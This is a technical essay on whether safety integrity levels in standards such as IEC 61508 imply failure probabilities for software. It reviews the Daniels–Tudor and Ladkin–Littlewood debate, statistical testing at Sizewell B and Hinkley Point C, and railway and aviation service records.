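Both columns come from the same formula, but IEC put in the lower edge of each band, and Ladkin and Littlewood put in the upper edge. For SIL 4, IEC's 460,000 demands would show that the PFD is below 10⁻⁵, which is better than anything in the band, although a function only needs a PFD below 10⁻⁴ to meet SIL 4. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, explain that the table makes a statistical error by treating the band as an interval with two ends, when users only want to know that the PFD is below the upper one. The error is on the safe side, because it makes the annex stricter than it needs to be. The hourly half of the table, as Daniels and Tudor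 reproduce it, also has an entry of 4.6 × 10⁵ hours for SIL 1 at 99%, which looks like a misprint because the pattern gives 4.6 × 10⁶.

Even a correct table is easy to misuse. Assessors have told Ladkin about many developers who want to look up their operating hours and read off a SIL. In one example, a client wants to claim SIL 3 for an operating system with about 100 million logged failure-free hours, twice what the formula requires at 99% confidence. But each run of an operating system lasts from start-up to shut-down, and its input is the whole timed sequence of everything it received in between. Such a sequence hardly ever occurs twice. The client would have to show that the sparse sample of sequences in the logs has the same distribution as those in the new application, and Ladkin and Littlewood can't see how anyone would do it. A further problem with Linux is that its runs don't begin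 from the same state, because it deliberately leaves part of its memory unset at start-up to seed its random-number generator.

They insist that the old and new profiles be identical, not just similar. Future use never matches past use that exactly, so in practice somebody has to judge whether the difference matters.

### The 2022 exchange

Daniels and Tudor argue that the Bernoulli model is "fundamentally flawed" for software because the probability of success usually varies from run to run. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answers their examples one by one, while Littlewood and Strigini sort the objections into three kinds. Some concern misuse of a model, as when testers draw an unrepresentative sample. Others concern the model's validity, or whether its assumptions fit the program. The rest concern the adequacy of the evidence, since there may be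 too little testing even with a valid model and a representative sample.

The most effective example is a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter on each run. After 65,535 runs the counter is at its maximum, so on the next run it returns to zero and the output is wrong. An engineer who had seen 65,535 clean runs and applied the formula would have 99% confidence in a PFD below about 7 × 10⁻⁵, inside the SIL 4 band, even though the next run was certain to fail.

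Ladkin agrees that the formula gives nonsense here, and explains that each run increases the counter, so the runs aren't independent and the model doesn't apply. Developers of safety functions commonly reset all memory before each run so that earlier runs can't affect later ones. But some functions must store data, such as earlier temperature readings to detect a fast rise. Ladkin and Littlewood handle such cases by treating everything the function receives between two resets as a single input. Littlewood and Strigini add that they published a way to deal with stored state in 1997, in guidelines for the European Space Agency.

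This answers the objection to the model, but the assessor still has to examine the design to find out whether the program keeps any state from one demand to the next, so even "black box" testing depends on some knowledge of the program's internals. If the test rig restarts the program before every test and the plant leaves it running for years, thousands of clean tests are no evidence about the counter.

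A program that can't handle 29 February would run for 35,040 hours without trouble if started on 1 March 2016, then fail on 29 February 2020. Daniels and Tudor think that, just before the failure, an engineer would have a high degree of confidence that the program was correct. Even if the model applied, it wouldn't support that confidence, because 35,040 hours without failure give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which doesn't reach SIL 1. Ladkin makes the more basic point that the date is an input to the program, so the engineer has tested only past dates and wants a conclusion about future ones. Littlewood and Strigini call this a textbook mistake, because a proper sample would cover all the dates on which the program will be used. Testers can get such a sample by setting the clock forward.

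That remedy works only if the testers know that the date is an input. Ladkin acknowledges this difficulty and describes a trial in the North Sea in which experimenters jammed the satellite positioning signals around a ship and its radar stopped working. The manufacturer said the radar didn't use those signals, and only inquiries to the component suppliers revealed that one small part took its timing from them. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket, where a small change in operational profile from Ariane 4 had catastrophic effects on the software. Both cases show that an engineer can assume a wrong operational profile in good faith. They don't count against the mathematics, but the formula has no term for this error.

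Daniels and Tudor also object that faults cluster. In one library of numerical routines, about 80% of the components had no known defect, so an engineer who finds one defect should expect more in the same component. Ladkin doesn't see what this has to do with the model, and for failure-free testing he is right. The PFD depends on how often the inputs reach a faulty part of the program, wherever that part is. Clustering matters more after a failure, because it gives the team a reason to suspect the neighboring code as well as the repaired line.

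Another worry is that software can have hidden modes. Excel 97 contained a flight simulator that opened after a particular series of keystrokes, and industrial software often has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job. Ladkin replies that if the triggering inputs occur by chance during use, the resulting failures are like any others and the model includes them. Ladkin and Littlewood had themselves warned that a supplier's records would probably omit a maintenance mode, and that a new plant might occasionally produce the combination of inputs that switches it on.

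Assigning a failure probability is much harder when an attacker plants a trigger and chooses when to set it off. Ladkin concedes that triggers that don't occur by chance make modeling difficult. A plant owner can't use a failure probability estimated from ordinary operation to judge the risk of sabotage.

The last example compares a million copies of a program that each run for one hour with one copy that runs for a million hours. The total running time is the same, but Daniels and Tudor deny that the short runs give any confidence that the program will last two hours. Ladkin restates the comparison in terms of demands, and thinks a million demands on one copy are practically the same Bernoulli process as one demand on each of a million copies. That is true of a trip that resets after each demand. For continuous operation he recommends a continuous-time model, but the objection applies to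 that model too. For example, if a controller loses a little memory every hour and stops on its fiftieth day, no number of one-hour runs would show the failure. The Poisson model is invalid here because the failure rate isn't constant over time, and testers would need runs at least as long as the longest period between restarts.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Daniels and Tudor allow that the assumption might hold for a simple interlock with no stored state. Littlewood wrote in 2015 that Bernoulli and Poisson processes are plausible models for many systems but clearly don't apply to all. They still disagree about how many safety functions qualify, and nobody in the exchange offers a count. Ladkin and Littlewood said in 2015 that they knew of very few cases in which anyone had adequately demonstrated the required software reliability to an assessor, though they thought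 such demonstrations should be routine.

Daniels and Tudor would rely on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software, and on the service record of airliners whose software met the aviation standard. Littlewood and Strigini reply that an appeal to decades of good service is itself a loosely stated statistical argument. Ladkin's example of a sensor company shows how hard such arguments are to avoid. The company's sensors have gone decades without a software failure, but their code is older than IEC 61508. Rewriting it to follow the standard would replace it with software that has no service record. An engineer deciding whether the old code is safer has to weigh its operating history, which requires statistics.

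### Sizewell B

The protection system of a nuclear reactor comes close to the stateless interlock that Daniels and Tudor would accept. Sizewell B, a pressurized water reactor in England, has two protection systems. A government minister told Parliament that the computer-based primary system would protect against all faults and a secondary system without computers would cover the more likely ones (Hansard, 1989).

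This arrangement kept the demand on the software modest. The protection as a whole needed a PFD of 10⁻⁷ (Littlewood and Strigini 2011, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*), but the primary system needed only 10⁻³. If the two systems failed independently, the secondary system would need a PFD of 10⁻⁴. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system*, report that the rates assigned to common-mode failures, rather than random hardware failures, limited the claims for both systems. In a common-mode failure, one cause disables several redundant parts together.

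Engineers later ran 5,000 simulated demands on the final version of the primary system to support a PFD of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence, for which the formula requires about 4,600. Bishop and Povyakalo explain why the assumptions were reasonable. The system resets after it shuts the reactor down, so the software starts each demand in the same state. The testers could identify the events that lead to a demand, such as a loss of coolant or a pump failure, estimate how often each occurs, and simulate its effect on temperatures, pressures and flows. They could also easily tell whether a test had succeeded, because the system should have shut the reactor down every time.

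Littlewood and Strigini cite the result in their 2022 letter as a requirement modest enough for statistical testing to demonstrate "with high confidence". The result is a good counterexample to the claim that software can't have a failure probability. It also shows how much the choice of table matters, since 5,000 failure-free demands are enough for SIL 3 by Ladkin and Littlewood's figures but only for SIL 2 by Annex D's.

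The testing took place after licensing, so it didn't decide whether the reactor could open. Such testing has since gained a larger role in British practice. *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*, by the University of Bristol, whose researchers developed some of the methods, quotes a senior inspector at the Office for Nuclear Regulation as saying that the regulator's guidance now recommends such tests. Kuball (2024), in slides for the power company EDF Energy, sets out conditions very like those at Sizewell: tests are drawn at random from the operational profile, they don't influence one another, and a checker catches every failure.

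In 2017, EDF planned to run 50,000 tests on the final protection software for the new reactors at Hinkley Point C. If all succeed, the formula gives 99% confidence in a probability of failure on demand (PFD) just below 10⁻⁴. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that the protection system of this type of reactor was supposed to achieve a PFD of 10⁻⁹. That many tests can support only a small part of such a claim.

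### The limits of demonstration

Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software to the level expected in aviation. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, the average time to failure is about ten billion hours. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

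The rate at which inputs arrive is as much an obstacle to testing as the strictness of the target. A flight-control program may handle ten inputs a second, each of which is another chance to fail. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month would need only 16 days of testing to meet the same target, if each test took a tenth of a second. They call this optimistic, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input and someone has to check every answer. The difference in input rate still helps explain why a reactor trip is so much easier to test than an autopilot.

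Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper has data from the debugging of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 seconds, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 seconds. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault. A cautious assessor therefore treats the repaired program as a new one and starts counting again from zero. Daniels and Tudor also require this after any change that the team can't justify ignoring.

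The aviation target is strict because small failure rates add up across a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They did not set a fixed limit on the failure probability anyone can demonstrate, although later writers often credited them with one of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. In 2011 they called it absurd to apply the same limit to every system. Computers had become fast enough to simulate far more tests, and the main doubt was becoming whether the test equipment and the checker could be trusted.

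Daniels and Tudor are right that a long record of running without failure proves little about a program whose stored state, hidden inputs or future use nobody has examined. But they haven't shown that such a program lacks a failure probability. Their example of the counter even assumes that it has one, because the example is convincing only if the engineer's estimate is far from the true chance of failure at the next run. Their critics have shown that it makes sense to read a software integrity level as a failure probability, and that testing can support modest figures for suitable functions. Nobody in the dispute thinks that testing before use can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ per hour for a flight-control program. Such a program may well be that reliable, but its makers would need other grounds for believing so.

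The difficulty of quantifying reliability in extreme cases can also discourage it in easier ones. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case. Standards committees are therefore unlikely to make quantification an explicit objective. A team that could have measured its software's failure probability may then follow the standard without doing so and miss a chance to reduce the risk.

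## Whether a numerical target for the function binds its software

IEC 61508 sets a failure rate for the safety function and a list of methods for the software inside it. Engineers who take an integrity level to mean only development rigor hold that the rate applies to the function but not to its software. Tudor (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, takes this view of British nuclear practice, where the standards' figures apply to the whole system. Tudor calls it nonsense to accept that software has a reliability, and would rather have a reason to trust the software. Ladkin and Littlewood hold that the rate applies to the software too.

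### The inheritance argument

Ladkin and Littlewood write that software "necessarily inherits a reliability requirement" from its function. Set out in premises, their argument runs:

1. The safety function must fail dangerously less often than some rate R.
2. Whenever the software fails dangerously and nothing else intervenes, the function fails dangerously.
3. So if nothing else intervenes, the software must fail dangerously less often than R, whether or not anyone calculates its rate.

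Suppose the controller that keeps a turbine from overspeeding may fail at most once in ten million hours. Every software failure that nothing catches is also a controller failure, so the software may have at most one uncaught failure in that time. This argument only requires counting failures. It doesn't require a Bernoulli or Poisson model, or the assumption that software and hardware fail independently, so Daniels and Tudor's objections to those models don't affect it.

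Daniels and Tudor also reject a looser argument, that software must have a failure rate because it is a component and every component contributes to a system's reliability. The inheritance argument derives a tolerable failure rate for the software from the tolerable failure rate of the function. It does not establish whether the software achieves that rate or whether anyone could show that it does.

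Ladkin (2016), in *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508*, reached a similar result from the wording of the standard. He belonged to the team that maintains it, and after several hours tracing its definitions, he concluded that a software safety requirement is a given reliability in carrying out safety functions, expressed to a given confidence. Ladkin (2013), in *IEC 61508 Weaknesses and Anomalies*, complains of a "culture of denial" about the inherited requirement, though he allows that there are exceptions. He thinks the requirement can go unnoticed because the standard doesn't make developers trace software requirements back to system requirements.

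### Three altimeters and a voter

Ladkin's *IEC 61508 Case Study* (2013) works through an invented example in which a plant that stores dangerous biological material in a built-up area uses drones for surveillance. Each drone has an automatic throttle, adapted from an airliner's, that idles the engines when the altimeters show that the ground is near. Altimeters fail fairly often and usually read zero when they do, so each drone carries three. A small program takes the majority reading. If one altimeter fails and the program wrongly outputs its false zero, the throttle idles the engines and the drone drifts down into the houses.

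The owner expects 200,000 hours of flying over 20 years. Her neighbors accept a risk that makes an accident less likely than not over that time, which Ladkin puts at 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The regulator asks her to list the possible causes of an accident, which include the voting program, and to show that each one stays below that figure.

The developer could answer that experienced people wrote the program in SPARK, a language designed for mathematical proof, or that the program decides correctly more than 96% of the time. In Ladkin's imagined case, the regulator would accept the second answer, but the developer gives the first. The regulator refuses approval because he can't determine from the developer's methods how often a drone will come down.

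The percentage can be so modest because the program has to settle a disagreement only after an altimeter has failed. Each altimeter fails about once in 100,000 hours, so one of the three fails at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the program then chooses wrongly 4% of the time, the rate of accidents from this cause is

3 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.04 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

or about half the allowance. Later in the story the developer realizes that the figure should have been 99%, and Ladkin leaves the reason as an exercise. It may be that other causes need a share of the same allowance.

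The owner argues in court that even if the program inherits a requirement, the requirement is too lenient to reach SIL 1, so IEC requires no proof that the program meets it. The regulator replies that he has a duty of care and can't approve a system when he knows nothing about how its software behaves. Ladkin gives no verdict. The dispute shows that a rate can bind software even when the standard doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets it, so a regulator who wants evidence has little in the standard to cite.

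### Whether the number covers software at all

One could resist the argument by denying that R covers software. *Concepts and Requirements*, a set of teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, presents the SIL table as a relationship between levels and measures for random hardware failures. European railway law has similar design targets. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)* (2022) describes them as requirements for random hardware failures and leaves systematic failures, which "cannot be quantified", to recognized standards. If R limits only hardware failures, the software inherits no numerical target from it.

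But R comes from a judgment about accidents. The owner of the pressure vessel chose one failure in 2,000 demands by asking how often people would tolerate a burst. A burst does the same harm whether a spring corroded or a programmer typed 80 instead of 8. If hardware failures alone reach the tolerable limit, any software failure pushes the total above it.

CENELEC keeps systematic failures out of the calculation in EN 50126. In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, Short replies that if these failures happen much more often than the tolerable rate, the function doesn't have the integrity it needs. He accepts that nobody can predict the software's contribution from the SIL measures, but says the failures still happen and engineers can count them afterwards.

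Short also thinks the two kinds of failure have more in common than the standards suggest. A component breaks because of heat, voltage and chemistry, so its failure is random only to someone who doesn't know the exact circumstances. Short sees the real difference in the defenses against each kind.

IEC's wording supports the wider reading of R. In a draft of the first edition, IEC (1997) asks for judgment about which precautions against systematic failures are "necessary to meet the target failure measures". The target therefore covers both kinds of failure, although the calculation covers only hardware.

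Under the railway rules, a project can meet the numerical target without considering software. But ERA lets the project call the risk acceptable only if it also controls systematic failures and integrates the equipment safely into the railway.

RTCA's disclaimer in DO-178C is also compatible with the inheritance argument. RTCA denies that a software level supplies a failure rate, but the aircraft may still need one. If a level A program caused the loss of an aircraft once in a million flight hours, that rate would be a thousand times the regulators' target for that condition, even if the developers had met every objective.

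Ladkin raises a difficulty for his own side. He thinks the best current methods can show that complex software meets the failure rate for SIL 1, but not the rates for SIL 2 to 4, which would require demonstrating that the software is perfect. He argues that a standard shouldn't routinely require something infeasible. That is a good reason to change what the standard requires people to prove, but it doesn't make an overspeeding turbine more tolerable, so the software's required failure rate stays the same.

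### Barriers between the software and the accident

The second premise does not hold when something else intervenes, as happens in many systems. Bishop describes a real system with 200,000 lines of new code. Its developers followed a SIL 1-compliant process and found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous. Bishop estimates that one or two dangerous faults remained. After 1,060 hours of final testing, his worst-case prediction was one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. The highest rate in the SIL 1 band is one every 100,000 hours. The system still met its actual safety requirements, because measures outside it dealt with many of the dangerous failures. It later ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure.

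To allow for such barriers, let m be the fraction of dangerous software failures that get past them. The requirement then becomes

m × (software failure rate) < R.

If one failure in 100 gets past the barriers, the software may fail up to 100 times as often as R allows. With no barriers, m is 1 and the original conclusion holds. Bishop treats it as obvious that, in the simple case, the software's dangerous failure rate must be below its SIL target. He objects to IEC giving every program the SIL of the whole function, whatever the design around it.

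When two channels run different programs, the target limits how often they fail together, so each program can be much less reliable than the function. Suppose the function may fail on one demand in 10,000 and each channel fails on one in 100. If the channels failed independently, the pair would just meet the target. But if the same unusual input makes both fail on one demand in 1,000, the pair misses the target by a factor of ten. In 2005, Bishop asked IEC to let developers make claims about these common faults. The 2010 rule for combining two elements partly does this by allowing one level of credit.

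Barriers change the number that the software has to meet but don't remove the need for one, because anyone who relies on a barrier has to know how often it will have to act. IEC recognized this in its 1997 rules for ordinary control systems, such as the one that keeps the vessel's pressure steady. If the owner doesn't want to treat the control system as safety-related, she has to support its claimed failure rate with data from operating experience, a recognized analysis or an industry database. She can't claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour unless the control system gets its own SIL. Operating experience includes any failures the software caused, so the rate covers software as well as hardware.

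The second premise also depends on what "fails" means. According to Daniels and Tudor, the flight-control software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents met its requirements, which led it to push the nose fully down after a sensor failed. If software fails only when it departs from its requirements, this software never failed, and the premise doesn't apply to it. The premise works if a dangerous software failure is any output that leaves the function undone or creates a hazard. The target then also limits mistakes in the requirements, and checking code against those requirements won't find such mistakes.

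### What a zero in the sum conceals

To check whether a function meets its target, designers add up the failure rates of its parts. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure*, a guide for users of its automation equipment, tells them to add the PFH values along the chain and compare the total with the limit for the SIL. Software usually has no entry in this sum, which has the same effect as entering zero for it. Rajaram (2020), writing for customers of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, explains that the calculation of hardware metrics excludes systematic failures because rigorous development takes care of them.

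Suppose that the turbine controller's target is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the upper edge of the SIL 3 band, and that its hardware contributes 4 × 10⁻⁸. A failure of either the hardware or the software is enough to defeat the function, so their rates add:

| Software rate, per hour | Total, per hour | Share of the target used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 40% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50% |
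| 10⁻⁶ | 1.04 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,040% |

In the first two rows the controller meets its target. In the third it misses the target by a factor of ten and falls in the SIL 1 band. The standard calculation gives the first row's result in all three cases because it omits software failures. The software's true failure rate could be zero if the program has no dangerous fault, but a designer who leaves the software out of the calculation hasn't shown that.

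After the hardware's share of the target, the software is left with an allowance of 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one dangerous failure in about 1,900 years. Showing at 95% confidence that the software stays within this allowance would take 50 million failure-free hours. If the project instead claims the target on the basis of compliance, as IEC permits, it assumes that the software stays within an allowance that appears nowhere in the project's documents.

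The missing entry can also lead to bad decisions. A designer who sees that 60% of the target is unused might switch to cheaper hardware with a rate of 9 × 10⁻⁸. The sum still meets the target, but the software's allowance shrinks from 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁸ without anyone telling the programmers. Or the designer might pay for better hardware and halve its rate to 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the software's true rate is 10⁻⁶, this improves the total by only about 2%. The money would have done more good if spent on reviewing the software or adding a barrier.

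### The level as a rule for allocating effort

A defender of the process-only reading can accept all of this. In its strongest form, the reading treats a level as a rule for allocating effort. Rigor costs money, and reviewers and time are limited, so a project should put the most effort into the software whose failure would do the most harm. To write such a rule, a committee has to rank functions by what depends on them and methods by how well they find mistakes, but it doesn't need to know how many failures each method prevents. ISO and RTCA already assign levels largely in this way.

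Under the rule, an assessor can check before the software enters service whether its developers followed the methods, but nobody can check a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour that early. The rule also avoids false precision, because a guessed software rate of 10⁻⁸ for the turbine would look as well founded in the table as the hardware figure beside it. An engineer can therefore accept that software has a required rate and still think that a standard should grade only the development work.

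Ladkin argues that the methods known to produce good software are best practice at every SIL, so tables that demand more rigor at SIL 4 than at SIL 1 are misleading. But he accepts that a project has to establish how critical its software is, and that SILs may be one way to do so.

Better tools weaken the obvious defense of the tables, which is the cost of formal methods. Daniels and Tudor report a 2018 trial at the University of Warwick in which reviewers looked for 48 errors planted in automotive designs. Reviewers found all 48 whether they worked by hand, with a conventional tool or with a formal verification tool. Those using the formal tool took 60% to 80% less time than the others and also found a 49th error that nobody had planted. Tudor's company makes that tool, and the trial covered only a few functions. If the saving holds more widely, there is less reason to reserve formal methods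 for the highest levels.

A project can use a rule for allocating effort to decide where to work hardest, but not to judge whether the result is good enough. The turbine controller may be the most carefully developed program on the site and still fail too often. Ladkin's regulator faced this problem when he asked how often drones would come down and the developer responded by describing good methods.

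### From a target to a claim of achievement

Redmill distinguishes a target from a claim of achievement. Under this distinction, an engineer may derive a requirement on the software from the function's target, with an allowance for barriers, but compliance with the level's methods does not show that the software meets that requirement.

Bishop calls the second inference an abuse of the standard, because any link between methods and failure rates can hold only on average. In his SIL 1 example, the development process complied with the standard, but the predicted failure rate missed the SIL 1 band by a factor of at least 35. Programs built with the same methods can also fail at different rates simply because they differ in size. Bishop writes that good commercial practice leaves about three faults per thousand lines, so the same methods might leave three faults in a thousand-line program and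 3,000 in a million-line one.

Redmill also warns against the opposite mistake, which is to call a system "SIL 2" when someone has only calculated or estimated its failure rate. A buyer would expect a supplier's claim of SIL 2 to mean that the developers used SIL 2 processes and that an independent assessor confirmed this. The turbine's supplier would make this mistake if it claimed SIL 3 based only on the 4 × 10⁻⁸ in the first row of the table. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that fulfilling a SIL means meeting both its hardware and its systematic requirements.

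Evidence from service could in principle justify inferring a failure rate from compliance. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish two claims that Daniels and Tudor might be making when they cite nearly 30 years of service under DO-178B and DO-178C. The first is that regulators accept compliance in place of evidence for 10⁻⁹, which is true. The second, that compliance assures 10⁻⁹, is much bolder. Proving it would require showing that most systems developed this way had achieved the rate, and that the link to the standard was strong enough for compliance to count as sufficient evidence. Even that would give only a rough probability that the methods will succeed on the next type of aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini expect that this probability would almost certainly still imply too high a chance of catastrophic failure over that type's lifetime, unless testing and operation reduced the chance.

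## Whether the prescribed process produces lower failure rates

Software at the highest integrity levels has caused few known accidents. That record could look the same if the prescribed methods made no difference, though many engineers take it as evidence that the methods work. SIL 4 software might fail rarely because its developers used the methods prescribed for SIL 4, or because the people who write railway signalling software are cautious, keep their programs small and test them for years.

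Telling these explanations apart requires comparing programs of similar size and purpose at different levels. Suppose a plant's SIL 3 trip has never failed and its SIL 1 alarm fails every few years. The trip's developers followed stricter rules, but they may also have had a simpler program to write and a larger budget. If the prescribed methods achieved the failure rates in the SIL table, similar programs would fail about a hundred times less often at SIL 3 than at SIL 1.

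### Accident-free hours on the railways

In 2019 Short, a retired engineer, tried to find out whether SIL 4 signalling achieves the rate its level suggests, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ unsafe failures per hour. He counted the hours of two kinds of equipment. Interlockings are the systems that stop signals and points from giving two trains conflicting routes. ERTMS on-board units supervise trains under the European train control system. Few manufacturers publish how many systems are in service, so Short worked mostly from data sheets and assumed that the numbers had grown steadily:

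| Equipment | Number in service | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|
| ERTMS on-board units | 12,950 vehicles by 2018 | 3 × 10⁸ |
| SSI interlockings | About 750 by 2007 | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| Westrace interlockings | 1,200 by 2014 | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| LockTrac L90 interlockings | About 400 by 2014 | 0.6 × 10⁸ |
| Elektra interlockings | 310 by 2016 | 0.5 × 10⁸ |
| Total | | 7.1 × 10⁸ |

Some of these figures are rough. Short reduced the ERTMS hours to a third because trains stand idle for much of the day and the published count covers vehicles under contract. He estimated the number of LockTrac interlockings from the 20,000 signals they control, assuming 50 signals each.

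He found no reports of an accident caused by an unsafe failure of SIL 4 signalling, and railway accidents attract so much attention that he is confident there had been none. Dividing zero accidents by the hours would give a rate of zero, which is too optimistic, so he assumed that one accident had happened:

1 / (7.1 × 10⁸) = 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per equipment hour.

A SIL concerns unsafe failures, most of which don't cause an accident. For example, a signal may wrongly show green when no other train is near. Hardly anyone publishes counts of such failures, so Short used the ratio of dangerous events to accidents for a different kind of event, trains passing red signals. From 1992 to 2001, slightly more than 200 trains a year in Britain passed a red signal in circumstances that could have caused an accident, and four accidents happened this way. That makes about 500 dangerous events for each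 accident. Short allowed for a range of 100 to 1,000, rounded the accident rate to 10⁻⁹ and multiplied the two to get 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour. This is the SIL 2 band, where failure rates are a hundred times higher than in the SIL 4 band.

Short blames the disappointing figure largely on missing data and conjectures what fuller data would show. He doubles the interlocking hours to allow for other makes. For every interlocking, he then adds the hours of 25 remote terminal units, which connect it to signals and points, and 25 axle counter evaluators, which use wheel counts to determine whether a section of track is clear. This brings the total to about 42 billion hours. With 500 unsafe failures, the rate is 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which he rounds to 10⁻⁸, the edge of the SIL 4 band. About 98% of those hours come from his assumptions about equipment he couldn't count.

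The conjecture also changes the unit for which the failure rate is measured. A function that protects one route needs an interlocking and several of the smaller boxes, and it may fail if any of them fails. Counting each box separately lowers the rate per box but does not make the route safer.

Short treats the single assumed accident as a conservative upper bound, but the formula for failure-free operation gives only 63% confidence that the true rate is below that bound. For 95% confidence, the bound would be three times higher, at 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour. With 500 failures for each accident, that would imply about 2 × 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band. These figures are all upper bounds, so the equipment may be far better than any of them. If Short had found ten times as many accident-free hours, his result would have improved tenfold with the same equipment.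 He documented too few hours to show that SIL 4 equipment performs better than SIL 2, but he hasn't shown that it performs no better.

The borrowed ratio is also uncertain because it rests on only four accidents, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 200 to 1,800. The ratio may also differ between the two kinds of event. Short reasons that in both cases a train moves where it shouldn't, and that the same circumstances usually prevent a collision. But a driver who passes a red signal has often started braking, while a driver shown a false green has no reason to. If an unsafe signal is more likely to cause an accident than a driver's error is, one accident implies fewer than 500 failures and Short's result is too pessimistic.

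Direct counts of failures would settle whether the process lowers failure rates, but few exist. Short knows at first hand of two or three unsafe failures, the number depending on whether one that happened in testing, before the equipment entered service, is included. The European Union Agency for Railways recorded just under 500 unsafe signalling failures a year from 2011 to 2015, but did not separate electronic equipment from older kinds. Any count would also miss some failures, because a wrong signal goes unreported if nobody sees it.

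Even a perfect count of SIL 4 failures would be little evidence of how well the SIL 4 methods work. SSI dates from 1985 and Elektra from 1989, before the European standards that assessors now apply to such equipment. Short includes both systems because their designers already followed the good practice that the standards later codified. That is a reasonable argument for counting their hours, but it means that some of the record comes from systems designed without the standards. Short also leaves out equipment at lower levels, because SIL 4 systems matter most and are easier to find. SIL 3 would have been a poor comparison for the software anyway, since EN 50128 prescribes the same measures for SIL 3 and SIL 4, but a comparison with SIL 2 could have helped show whether the stricter methods make a difference.

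### One SIL 1 project in detail

The 200,000-line SIL 1 program that Bishop describes has much better data than the railway, because its developers recorded their 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous. Bishop used the trend in discoveries to estimate how many remained. The table sets his worst-case predictions against the 3,000 hours of later operation:

| | Prediction | Later operation |
|---|---|---|
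| Remaining faults | 20 to 40 | 7 found |
| Remaining dangerous faults | 1 to 2 | None found |
| Mean time between failures | 72 to 144 hours | About 430 hours |
| Mean time between dangerous failures | 1,440 to 2,880 hours | At least 3,000 hours, at 63% confidence |

The program did better than predicted, as expected, since the prediction was a worst case. There was still no evidence that it reached SIL 1, which requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. Bishop tries a more generous calculation, which assumes that 3% of failures are dangerous because 3% of the faults were. That gives 14,000 hours between dangerous failures, about a seventh of the SIL 1 minimum, and he calls the assumption quite unjustified. The inputs that trigger dangerous faults might be rarer or more common than those that trigger harmless ones.

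Bishop considers the data fairly typical of SIL 1 developments, so the failure can't be blamed on an unusually poor project. He also calculates that developers using the same process on a 10,000-line program would make about 40 faults, one of them dangerous. An average of about 0.05 dangerous faults would remain after release, which would meet the SIL 1 target. The same team using the same methods could therefore achieve the failure rate that the level suggests on the smaller program but not on the larger one.

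This is strong evidence against inferring a failure rate directly from a list of methods, but weaker evidence about whether stricter methods help, because the SIL 3 methods might have left far fewer dangerous faults in the same 200,000 lines. Bishop calculates that each step up the scale requires a tenfold cut in the density of dangerous faults, or a thousandfold cut from SIL 1 to SIL 4. He thinks this partly justifies the extra rigor at higher levels, but concedes that it isn't easy to determine how much that rigor reduces the density in practice.

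### The aviation record

Shooman's *Avionics software problem occurrence rates* (1996) estimated failure rates from American federal aviation databases. According to Short, Shooman found evidence suggesting a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe. Short says that such studies of critical software in service are hard to find.

A rate below 10⁻⁷ is impressive, but the regulators' target for a catastrophic failure condition is a hundred times stricter. An estimate from such databases also depends on people reporting problems and recognizing that software caused them.

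Daniels and Tudor (2022) look at accidents rather than reported problems. They count 27,012 commercial jets in service worldwide, and they know of no hull loss (an aircraft damaged beyond repair) in passenger service that anyone has ascribed to DO-178B or DO-178C software failing to implement its requirements correctly. From this record of nearly 30 years, they conclude that meeting the standard's objectives has been sufficient for the software side of certification.

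Their wording leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe. Daniels and Tudor describe several, and they regard requirements as the main weakness in avionics. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw. The software had delayed the ground spoilers and reverse thrust because it was required to wait until both main landing gear legs registered the aircraft's weight. In 2007 another A320 overran the runway at São Paulo. The pilot had put only one thrust lever into reverse, and under the requirements neither reverser could deploy unless both levers were at idle or in reverse.

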